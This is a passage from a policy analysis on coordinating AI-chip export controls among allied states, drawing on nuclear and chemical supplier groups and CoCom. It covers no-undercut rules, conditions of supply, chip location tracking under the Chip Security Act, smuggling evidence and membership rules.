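Now suppose the buyer needs two different machines, one that only A makes and one that only B makes, and neither is useful alone. The buyer still has 5 to spend and pays each state 2.5. If both sell, each ends up with 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, the same as in the first game. But if either refuses, the project stops, the buyer spends nothing and both states get 0.

| | B refuses | B sells its machine |
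|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| A sells its machine | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 |

A can now guarantee an outcome of 0 by refusing, without trusting B or even talking to it. No one can undercut A, so the club needs neither a penalty nor a notification.

This result depends on the price, however. If each machine sells for 5, both states gain 2 when they sell, and neither has a reason to refuse. A sole supplier can stop a project but may not want to.

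States may also differ in how much they worry. Suppose each machine sells for 5, and selling would lose A 6 in security but B only 3. A refuses, because selling would leave it at −1, and B loses a deal that would have been worth 2. If the two had been rivals with the same machine, B would have sold it and A could not have stopped the sale. The less worried state therefore decides what the buyer gets when the two are rivals, but the more worried state decides when each is the sole supplier of a different part. In that second case, the less worried state may ask for something in return for its lost sales.

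Many real buyers can use one machine without the other, for a different product or as a reserve. In that case, if A refuses to sell, the project can't go ahead, but B can still sell its machine for 5 and A gets nothing. If the project would do 6 worth of harm to each state, both want it stopped, but each would rather the other gave up its sale.

### Etching tools, memory and lithography

Etching tools are closest to the first game. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States compete with Tokyo Electron in Japan, so a factory that one government refuses can often buy from the other country. The foreign direct product rule currently prevents part of this, but Japan's exemption for chipmaking equipment leaves Japan free to approve a sale that the United States has refused. A no-undercut promise between the two countries would therefore rule out sales that current rules allow.

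The rule would bind only members, and China has its own makers of etching machines, such as AMEC and Naura. If an outsider can supply an equally good machine, a member that refuses a sale loses the income without stopping the buyer. Members would therefore have to limit the rule to tools that Chinese companies can't yet match, and review the list of tools as those companies improve.

Samsung and SK hynix compete fiercely in high-bandwidth memory, but one ministry in Seoul can refuse sales by both, so the rivalry that matters for the club is between them and Micron. If Washington refused a Micron sale and Seoul approved a Korean one, the refusal would have little effect on the buyer, because the Korean companies have most of the market. The foreign direct product rule substitutes for an agreement here too, because Korean companies need a US licence to sell such memory to China.

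South Korea would also lose far more sales than the United States by refusing, so a rule that treats both governments equally would put most of the cost on Seoul. South Korea could reasonably ask for compensation, perhaps the licence exemptions that Japan and the Netherlands already have.

The most advanced lithography machines, known as EUV machines, fit the second game. Only ASML sells them, so a refusal by the Dutch government stops the sale and no other government can reverse it. A no-undercut rule would therefore add nothing. The outcome depends on whether the Dutch government wants to refuse, which explains why American diplomacy has concentrated on it.

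ASML competes with Nikon of Japan in the previous generation of machines, which use immersion lithography, so the Netherlands and Japan are rival suppliers of these. This may be one reason Washington brought both governments into the 2023 arrangement rather than making a deal with the Dutch alone.

For finished AI chips, the club would also need a better definition of an essentially identical export. The Australia Group's test for equipment requires the same consignee, so a network that buys chips for resale can get around it by registering a new company in an afternoon. The club could instead compare the owner and the data centre, and treat any two chips above the same performance threshold as similar. An order for AMD chips would then count as essentially identical to a refused order for Nvidia chips if both were going to the same data centre.

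### When the leading supplier changes its mind

The no-undercut rule protects a government that refuses an export from being undercut by its partners, but it doesn't protect the partners if that government later decides to sell. Under the Australia Group's version, a government can rescind its refusal without asking anyone, which ends the other members' duty to consult.

Something similar happened with computers in 2002. Wassenaar members had agreed to control computers that could perform more than 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. The United States kept that figure on its control list but let exporters ship much faster machines without a licence. In January 2002 it raised the limit for licence-free exports to countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 million. GAO reports that several members accused the United States of acting unilaterally. Eight months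 later, the group raised its threshold to 190,000 million.

The United States has since done much the same with AI chips, this time with no group to consult. In April 2025 it began to require licences for Nvidia's H20. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant them, and in August it agreed to issue them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with 25% going to the government. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. The move to case-by-case review followed in January 2026.

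In terms of the first game, the payments raised the American government's own earnings from a sale. They also made it harder to present a refusal to sell as purely a security decision, since the government had shown that it would change such a decision for money.

No ally had refused the same chips to the same buyers, so even a strict no-undercut rule would not have applied to the H200 sale. But the sale weakened the effect of Dutch and Japanese refusals to export chipmaking equipment, even though processors and lithography machines are far from essentially identical. The Netherlands and Japan restrict this equipment partly to limit how many advanced processors China can produce, and a Chinese company that can buy finished processors has less need for the machines.

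The allies couldn't easily have stopped it either. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, and the chip's memory comes mostly from South Korea, so in principle either government could have held up the parts. But the chips must first go to an American laboratory for testing, so they leave Taiwan bound for America, and Taiwan's licensing officers have little reason to refuse the shipment.

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. The argument is serious, and if it is right, refusing to sell does less good than it seems to. But Washington rejects nearly the same argument when ASML's finance chief makes it for selling lithography machines to China. Those machines do stay useful for much longer than chips. The United States would need to persuade its partners that this difference justifies the sales, and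 they will notice that the exception favours an American company.

According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The licensing policy remains in place as a precedent.

The AI Overwatch Act would make another reversal harder by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and giving Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which would otherwise be an obvious way around a ban on shipments.

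A partner government can rely more on a ban in law than on a licensing policy, because the administration can't drop the ban in exchange for a share of the revenue. The Dutch could block the sale of a chipmaking machine to China knowing that the best American chips would stay off the Chinese market for at least a year and a half. They would have less assurance about the H200, which could still be sold unless Congress objected. Congress would base that decision on American interests, and the reported terms of the bill give allies no say.

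A chip club could fill this gap by extending the duty to consult. Before a member withdrew a refusal or relaxed a policy that the others had matched, it would have to notify them and wait a set time for their views. It could then go ahead even if they objected. The 30 days that the United States sets aside for Congress would also be long enough to hear from the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments. US officials might object to discussing a presidential decision with foreign governments in advance, but those governments would accept the same delay whenever they wanted to make a sale that the United States had refused.

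## Conditions of supply: what the buyer must accept

A government can approve a sale with conditions instead of refusing it. The buyer, or the buyer's government, must accept these conditions before delivery. The NSG sets more demanding conditions than the other supplier groups do.

### Buying a reactor

When a country without nuclear weapons wants to buy a power reactor from an NSG member, its government first gives the supplier's government a formal assurance that it won't use the reactor or the fuel to make a nuclear explosive. The power company can't give this assurance because it can't bind the state.

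The country must also have an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that puts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, present and future. The NSG's members adopted this condition in 1992. The original guidelines required safeguards only on the goods supplied, so a country could buy an inspected reactor, train its engineers on it, and run a weapons programme elsewhere that inspectors had no right to visit.

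The buyer must protect the reactor and its fuel against theft. Before it passes any of the goods on, the next recipient's government must give the same assurances. The original supplier must also consent before the most sensitive items, such as heavy water, weapons-usable material and enrichment equipment, go to another country.

NSG members must meet these conditions themselves when they buy, and most of them import a good deal, according to the group's account, reissued by the IAEA. In 2005 the members added the condition that a country buying nuclear goods must have effective export controls. They also set up a procedure for suspending supplies to a country that breaks its safeguards agreement, although each government still decides for itself whether to suspend them.

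### Why the inspectors matter

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. IAEA inspectors visit, count and measure the material, take samples, and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They aim to notice if 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

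A supplier's officials can therefore check that the buyer has an agreement in force and that the IAEA has reported no serious problem, instead of sending their own engineers to watch a reactor for 40 years. One set of inspections serves every supplier, and the buyer doesn't have to let a competitor's staff into its plants. The condition also adds no new obligation for most buyers, because the NPT already requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards.

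Inspectors can miss things, as they did when Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb at sites it hadn't declared. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, sometimes at short notice.

The other two groups ask for less. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, a member can deal with resale in one of three ways before it approves an export. It can satisfy itself that the buyer won't re-export the goods, satisfy itself that the buyer's government would control a re-export under the same guidelines, or get a promise that the buyer will ask for consent first. If an item could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, partners in the MTCR want the buyer's government to promise that nobody will change the item's use, modify it, copy it or pass it on without consent.

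No international body checks what happens to a missile part after delivery, so the exporting country has to check for itself or trust the buyer's promise. There is no inspectorate for biological weapons either. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects for chemical weapons, but the Australia Group doesn't make supply depend on its findings.

### India and Pakistan

India has never joined the NPT and doesn't let inspectors into its military reactors, so it can't meet the 1992 condition. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to work towards civilian nuclear trade, and in September 2008 the NSG made an exception for it. Members may now sell India nuclear goods for civilian facilities that the IAEA inspects.

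India made several commitments in exchange. It separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspection and promised to sign an Additional Protocol. It also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the NSG's guidelines in its own exports, and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Supporters could fairly say that inspectors gained access to plants they previously had no right to see. Critics replied that uranium is interchangeable. India's mines were producing too little for its power stations, and once the inspected reactors ran on imported fuel, India could keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Inspectors at the civilian plants couldn't object, because India would be using the imported fuel as it had promised.

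Pakistan is also outside the NPT and has uninspected military facilities, but the NSG never made an exception for it. By the time China joined the group in 2004, it had built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and agreed to build a second. It then supplied two more there and two larger ones near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024. China says the later reactors fall under a cooperation agreement that predates its membership. The United States and others disputed this but had no way to stop the sales.

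Inspectors do visit the reactors that China supplied. In both countries, the older requirement for safeguards on imported goods survived, but the stricter requirement for safeguards on all of the country's nuclear activities did not hold once a powerful member wanted to sell. A chip club should expect the same pressure, and a rule about the chips themselves would probably last longer than a rule about everything the buyer's country does with AI.

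### How many chips go missing

The evidence that AI chips reach forbidden buyers is now strong, although the quantities are uncertain. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smugglers would create such a gap if they hid the goods from Malaysian officials and declared them on arrival. The gap isn't proof, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If the whole gap were eight-chip servers at about $300,000 each, it would come to roughly 85,000 chips.

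Smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company with close ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and US officials suspect it also smuggled some chips into China.

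Nvidia disputes the scale of the smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" after banned B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. 85,000 chips may be few compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but they matter far more to a country that can't buy the best ones legally.

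American prosecutors have brought several cases, including one in March 2026 that charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to peel labels off and stick them back on. A licence condition that nobody checked would have done little to stop such a scheme.

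### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

One way to check a chip's location is to use a trusted computer, called a landmark server, which sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular key produced the answer, and measures how long the exchange took.

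A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. It has to go there and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If a chip responds in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the server and can't be in China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take about 20 milliseconds to respond.

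A slow answer proves much less. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds, it could be in China, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. An owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a smuggler can't pass the check by using a relay in Singapore that forwards the question to China. The extra trip takes too long. But the method depends on protecting the chip's secret key, because a smuggler who copied it could put it in a small computer near the server and answer from there.

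Tim Fist, a former engineer cited in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects the method to show which country a chip is in. This is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to rule China out, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs for its own calculation.

Location signals also can't show who is using a chip. If a company in Malaysia rents its chips to Alibaba, each chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. The signals don't show who owns a chip either. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. And a chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken, or still in its box. A useful rule would have to make owners explain why a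 chip isn't responding.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures bound for the defence bill, would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting AI chips from the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), though the final wording may differ. His version would have the Commerce Department require a chip security mechanism, a technical or physical measure that shows whether someone has diverted an exported chip. Officials could choose from several kinds of mechanism and vary them by region and company.

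| Option | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | The chips were in the approved building on the day of the visit | The owner can prepare for a visit it expects |
| Attestations by a trusted operator | A company that controls the chips says they are all accounted for | The check relies on the operator's honesty |
| Location signals | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | Someone may have copied the key, and the user remains unknown |

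Only American companies, their subsidiaries and other operators that the department judged reliable could give attestations. They would have to control the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. This would suit a large American cloud company with data centres abroad, which could sign a statement instead of installing anything. In a chip club, Japan and South Korea would presumably want their own companies to have the same option.

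The text also has limits that favour the industry. It does not direct officials to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), a location check that needs new hardware, or any check on chips inside the United States. It would therefore not cover chips that the Chinese-owned companies in California kept there.

The deadlines are fairly long. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the department would have to report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and require the first mechanisms by the end of December. A review of stronger mechanisms would follow a year later, and officials could take up to two more years, until the end of 2030, to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days rather than a year to require the first mechanisms.

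Some of the duties have also become weaker. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required the final rule to make companies report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may include" such a duty, and a central record of where each chip is and who uses it is also optional. If companies don't have to report chips that stop responding, a smuggler's simplest method would be to unplug the network cable.

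Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare for them. The dummy servers in the warehouse suggest this is a real danger. Nuclear inspectors deal with it by arriving at short notice and choosing for themselves what to examine.

Random audits needn't be expensive, because an inspector can check a small sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and the owner has sold 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one that is missing. If only 100 chips were missing, the same chance would require a sample of nearly 3,000. The inspector should also have each chip sign a random number on the spot, since a label can be loosened with a hair dryer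 and moved to another chip.

### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already had much of the technology built in, and independent experts Reuters consulted agreed.

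Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation at global scale before the law takes effect, arguing that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

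Nvidia settled part of the argument on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool had been optional and already covered more than 100,000 chips. A small program on the customer's servers reports which chips are present and what state they are in. The system combines these reports with communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

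Tracking now appears feasible when the customer cooperates. It is still unclear whether it works when the customer doesn't, because the program runs on machines that the customer controls, and most of the 100,000 chips belong to companies that chose to install it. Ansari suggests a sensible standard borrowed from the IAEA, which is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find, even if the hardware can't prevent it.

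### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Tracking individual chips is like the NSG's older condition, under which inspectors watched only the goods supplied. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the 1992 condition, because a new International AI Agency would certify a country's regulation by looking at all the large AI systems trained there. Belfield proposes to build up to this in four phases.

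The first is a registry in which every leading chip has a unique identity number. Inspectors need such a list to draw a random sample, and customs officers could use it to look up a chip they found and see where it should be.

The second phase adds random audits and a chain of custody, which records each change of hands from factory to scrapyard. The chain of custody is the chip counterpart of retransfer consent. If an owner sold its chips, the new owner would be recorded and, in a strict version, the supplier's government would have to approve the sale first. Second-hand sales will matter more as data centres replace their chips, since buyers in China may still want chips that are too slow for an American cloud company.

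In the third phase, chipmakers build security features into the hardware. The most ambitious would count a chip's calculations, so that an inspector could tell whether the owner had trained a very large model. Ansari describes one design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and can stop the chip when it reaches its computation limit. Together the blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, which is easier to protect but may slow the chip down. A third adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips. It would be the cheapest design but also the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed those counters to find faults rather than to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

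None of these exists in a form that an inspector could rely on. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years until enough of the new chips are in use. Even if companies started now, they would not reach that point until the middle of 2032 at the earliest. Location checks with existing chips could be working years before then.

In the fourth phase, the agreement backs up the agency's safeguards, and suppliers withhold leading chips from states that don't take part. In return, Belfield would have the agency also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries with nuclear medicine and power. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

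The India case points to a weakness in the plan. A country with both imported and domestic chips can let inspectors watch the imported ones run hospital software while it trains a military model on the others. The agency would have to inspect both kinds to prevent this, and a country with its own chip industry has the least need to agree. Nearly every country imports all its chips, though, and for those countries a condition covering only imported chips would be much the same as one covering all chips.

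### Who would do the inspecting

The IAEA opened in 1957, 18 years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met, and the NPT gave IAEA inspectors a legal basis for visiting most countries. The NSG's conditions of supply only had to refer to these existing inspectors, whereas a chip club would have no equivalent body to refer to.

Chipmakers are the quickest option because they know their customers and can reach their products through software. Nvidia says it already visits customers to check that chips are still where they should be. But a company that earns money from a buyer has a reason not to look too closely. In October 2026, US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). According to Grunewald, after the authorities in Singapore detained a Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the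 Commerce Department officials investigating the company to ask what was going on. A supplier may have good reasons to make such a call, but an inspector should not be in a position where it needs to.

American officials could inspect the chips instead, and the Chip Security Act would let them verify where exported chips are and who owns them. Many governments would find this hard to accept as a permanent arrangement. A data centre can hold a country's tax records and hospital files, and the buyer's government may suspect that the inspectors want more than to identify the chips. Dutch objections to American rules on Dutch companies suggest that even close allies would want a say.

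A small joint inspectorate of the club's members would probably be the best start. Its staff could come from several countries, including some that make no AI chips, and each export licence could give them the right to visit. The inspectors would need to see the chips and have them respond to a random number, but wouldn't need to read anything stored on them. Belfield describes a similar way to find secret training runs, in which an auditor sends challenges to random chips and notes which ones are too busy to respond in time. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

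The inspectorate would have no treaty behind it, but it would have good leverage over honest and dishonest buyers alike, because AI companies want new chips every year or two. A buyer who turned an inspector away would soon miss a delivery. A reactor runs for decades, so its supplier has fewer chances to penalize a buyer this way.

Checking buyers' security would require inspectors with different skills. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires buyers to protect nuclear material against theft, but in AI the trained model is often more worth stealing than the chip. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs. If a club required that level of protection from foreign buyers, it would have to require it from its own companies too.

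### The least demanding supplier

If only some suppliers insist on a condition, the buyer can go to one that doesn't. In 1979 Argentina wanted a heavy-water reactor, and Canada offered one on condition that Argentina accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. West Germany required safeguards only on the goods it supplied. Argentina bought the German reactor, although the Canadian one was cheaper. Once all the main suppliers had adopted the wider condition in 1992, a buyer could no longer avoid it by switching from one to another.

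For leading AI chips, the United States could remove much of this choice by itself, since Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American. But a company in another country could design a competing chip and sell it without tracking. Huizenga's text puts the duty on companies that design chips and leaves out foundries that only manufacture them. A new designer would still need TSMC or Samsung to make an advanced processor and, for most purposes, Korean memory. If Taiwan and South Korea let their companies supply only designers that built in the agreed mechanism, the condition would cover nearly every leading chip, wherever its designer was based. This may be the strongest practical reason to have a club, because no American law on finished chips achieves this coverage as reliably.

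China would remain outside the club. Huawei can offer chips without tracking, and SMIC can make them without Taiwan's permission. Huizenga's text would let officials waive the requirements if foreign chips without such mechanisms became plentiful enough to put American companies at an undue disadvantage and other export control powers hadn't solved the problem. They would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures justifying the waiver.

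How many buyers would switch depends on how burdensome the condition is. If the same work cost 40% more on Huawei's chips, an ordinary cloud company would put up with a small program on its servers and an occasional visit. It would be less willing to accept chips that a foreign agency could disable. Buyers who plan to resell the chips or hide how they use them would pay the most to avoid tracking.

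If buyers who refused the club's conditions went to Huawei, the club would lose little as long as its only aim was to keep chips from China. China already has Huawei's chips, and each one sold abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese companies. But the club would lose a good deal if it wanted every large AI system inspected, because it would have no inspectors in the data centres it most wanted to see. It would then need either China's agreement to the same condition or a lasting lead over China's chips.

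## Membership and consensus: who joins and how the group decides

A chip club's founders would have to choose members carefully. The existing supplier groups decide by consensus, so any government they admit can block later decisions, including its own expulsion.

### How a state joins

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) considers several factors when a state wants to join. The state should be able to supply goods on the group's lists, including goods that only pass through its territory. It should follow the group's guidelines and have an export control law that implements them. It should also belong to the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty and comply with it fully. Existing members must agree by consensus to invite the state, which must then accept both the nuclear and the dual-use guidelines. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces this procedure to a 1993 meeting in Lucerne.

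Members can disagree about how much each factor matters. The main example is India, which has never joined the NPT. The group has discussed admitting India since 2011 but has not done so. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that in 2016 China moved from vague reluctance to what looked like outright refusal. If India were admitted, it could block any application from Pakistan.

The Australia Group's procedure is stricter on paper. A government first sends the chair a note expressing interest, and the members decide whether to consider an application at all, which spares the candidate a lot of work if the answer is no. If they agree, the candidate submits details of its laws and policies, the members question it, and they decide by consensus. According to the Australia Group's *Membership*, a candidate must meet every criterion without exception. It must:

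- belong to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons and be in good standing
- make, export or tranship goods on the group's lists
- control every listed item, with penalties that it is willing to enforce
- be able to exchange information on refused exports in confidence

Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined the Australia Group since 2007. India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group had stalled, but it could join the Australia Group because it belongs to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and because China had no vote.

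The requirement to supply listed goods would keep a chip club small. The clause on transit could widen membership, since Singapore and Malaysia both handle large numbers of AI servers bound for other countries.

### Following the rules without joining

An adherent is a state outside a group that declares it will follow the group's guidelines. The Australia Group created a procedure for this in 2014. A government notifies the chair, and nobody has to approve the declaration or check that the government keeps to it. Kazakhstan became an adherent in 2015, and by mid-2025 no other country had done so. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but hadn't sent the notification. The NSG has six adherents and the MTCR has four.

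Brockmann suggests that few governments adhere partly because some see adherence as second-class membership and others think their treaty obligations are enough. The benefits are also modest, mainly briefings, invitations and help with applying the lists. Adherence doesn't lead automatically to membership, which always requires a consensus decision.

Adherents don't necessarily support the groups politically. Kazakhstan, for example, voted for all three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology that China has sponsored in the United Nations General Assembly since 2021. Many states understood these resolutions as an attack on the supplier groups.

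Many more countries use the lists without declaring that they do. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Most countries that have since set up such controls use some version of the Australia Group's lists, often copied from the EU's.

A chip club would have more to offer its adherents, because few others can supply the chips they want. It could give them faster licences, or replace a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Unlike the Australia Group, it would need to check that adherents applied the rules before rewarding them.

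### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, shows the drawbacks consensus can have. It began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes it as part of an American effort to bring Russia and its former allies into a cooperative order after the Cold War. The negotiations took almost three years. Russia was suspicious but willing to try, and the negotiators could leave China out because it was still a small producer.

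Since 2022 Russia has blocked major additions to the Wassenaar lists. Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, and Emily Weinstein of CSET pointed out in the trade journal WorldECR (2022) that the other members couldn't remove Russia even for invading Ukraine, a fellow member, because Russia would have to consent. Russia also chaired the MTCR that year.

But Russia doesn't block everything. A statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) records changes to both of its lists after the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025, all while Russia was a member. Russia may be more cooperative there because it sells reactors abroad and has little to gain from loose nuclear rules, whereas the Wassenaar lists cover electronics that it needs for its war.

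Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, which still changes its lists regularly. It also helps that Australia, the permanent chair, issues a statement in its own name after each annual meeting, so no member can hold up the text, and the statement can criticise particular countries. Other groups have struggled even to find a chair acceptable to all members.

Yet the Australia Group has also gone ten years without a major reform. Its members meet at most twice a year, and critics say senior politicians pay it little attention. A group that excludes hostile governments avoids deliberate obstruction, but its friendly members can still put off difficult decisions.

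Governments that agree about weapons may also disagree about trade. The United States and South Korea, for example, would almost certainly both be founders of a chip club. In May 2023, China barred operators of its critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. According to Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026), South Korea did not stop Samsung and SK hynix from taking over the sales Micron lost.

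### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

Many advocates of a chip club have in mind the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an older body that coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. The United States and eight Western European countries had agreed on common control lists by January 1950. At its largest, CoCom had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

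Britain and France led the early negotiations over CoCom. They had become more worried about trade with the Soviet Union after learning of its progress towards an atomic bomb, and American officials thought other Europeans would be more likely to join if the British took the lead. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, explains that CoCom set the pattern for later groups. It had no treaty, its members applied controls through national law, and they changed the lists by consensus.

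CoCom was more secretive than the nuclear, chemical and missile supplier groups. The United States revealed its existence only in 1953, and the members never published its control lists, so historians have had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists. Secrecy protected European governments from criticism at home and from Soviet retaliation. A chip club could keep its discussions private, but it would have to publish its lists because exporters need to know which products require a licence.

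CoCom also decided on individual exports. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive listed goods to a communist country had to ask for an exception, and every other member had to agree. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most.

CoCom's unanimity rule let a single member weaken controls by keeping a new product off the list, as Russia does at Wassenaar, or strengthen them by blocking a sensitive sale that the 16 other governments were willing to allow. Under that rule, the United States would have needed Dutch and Japanese consent to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

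| | CoCom | NSG, Australia Group and MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at most | 48; 42 plus the EU; 35 | 42 |
| Named targets | Communist states | None | None |
| Control lists | Secret | Published | Published |
| Changes to the lists | All must agree | All must agree | All must agree |
| Sale of a sensitive item | All must agree | Each government decides, but consults any member that has refused the same sale | Each government decides |

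### Why the allies went along

European governments had more trade with the communist countries to lose than the United States did. They stayed together in CoCom's early years because the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 made the threat seem urgent and because they depended on American money to rebuild after the Second World War. In 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, which barred "military, economic, or financial assistance" to a country that failed to embargo strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

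The agreement on a broad embargo didn't last long. By the mid-1950s the European members were pressing for shorter lists, and CoCom started to remove goods. By the 1980s Europe and Japan had leading manufacturers of their own and suspected Washington of wording the list to cover those firms' products but not those of their American competitors (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*).

Enforcement was also weak. In 1981 Soviet buyers approached Toshiba's machine tool business, which agreed to supply equipment for making submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, helped calibrate the tools. The propellers made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, and one estimate put the cost of new American tracking technology at $8 billion. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000. Investigators then discovered that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy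 and the United Kingdom on similar sales since the early 1970s.

CoCom's veto had no effect on these sales because the companies never asked for an exception. In 1988 Congress responded with a law that let the United States punish foreign companies for breaking CoCom's rules. Bown notes that the harsher such penalties are, the less willing an ally will be to put a new product on the list. The same could happen in a chip club that relied on American sanctions.

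CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members closed it in March 1994. The Battle Act's threat to cut off American aid would have little effect now, since the Netherlands and Japan don't depend on that aid. The MATCH Act relies instead on Dutch and Japanese companies' need for American technology.

### Proposals for a new regime

Members of Congress have called for a new CoCom since at least 1999. The idea revived around 2020, and supporters saw an opportunity in 2022, when the United States and 37 other governments imposed similar controls on Russia within weeks, without using any existing group.

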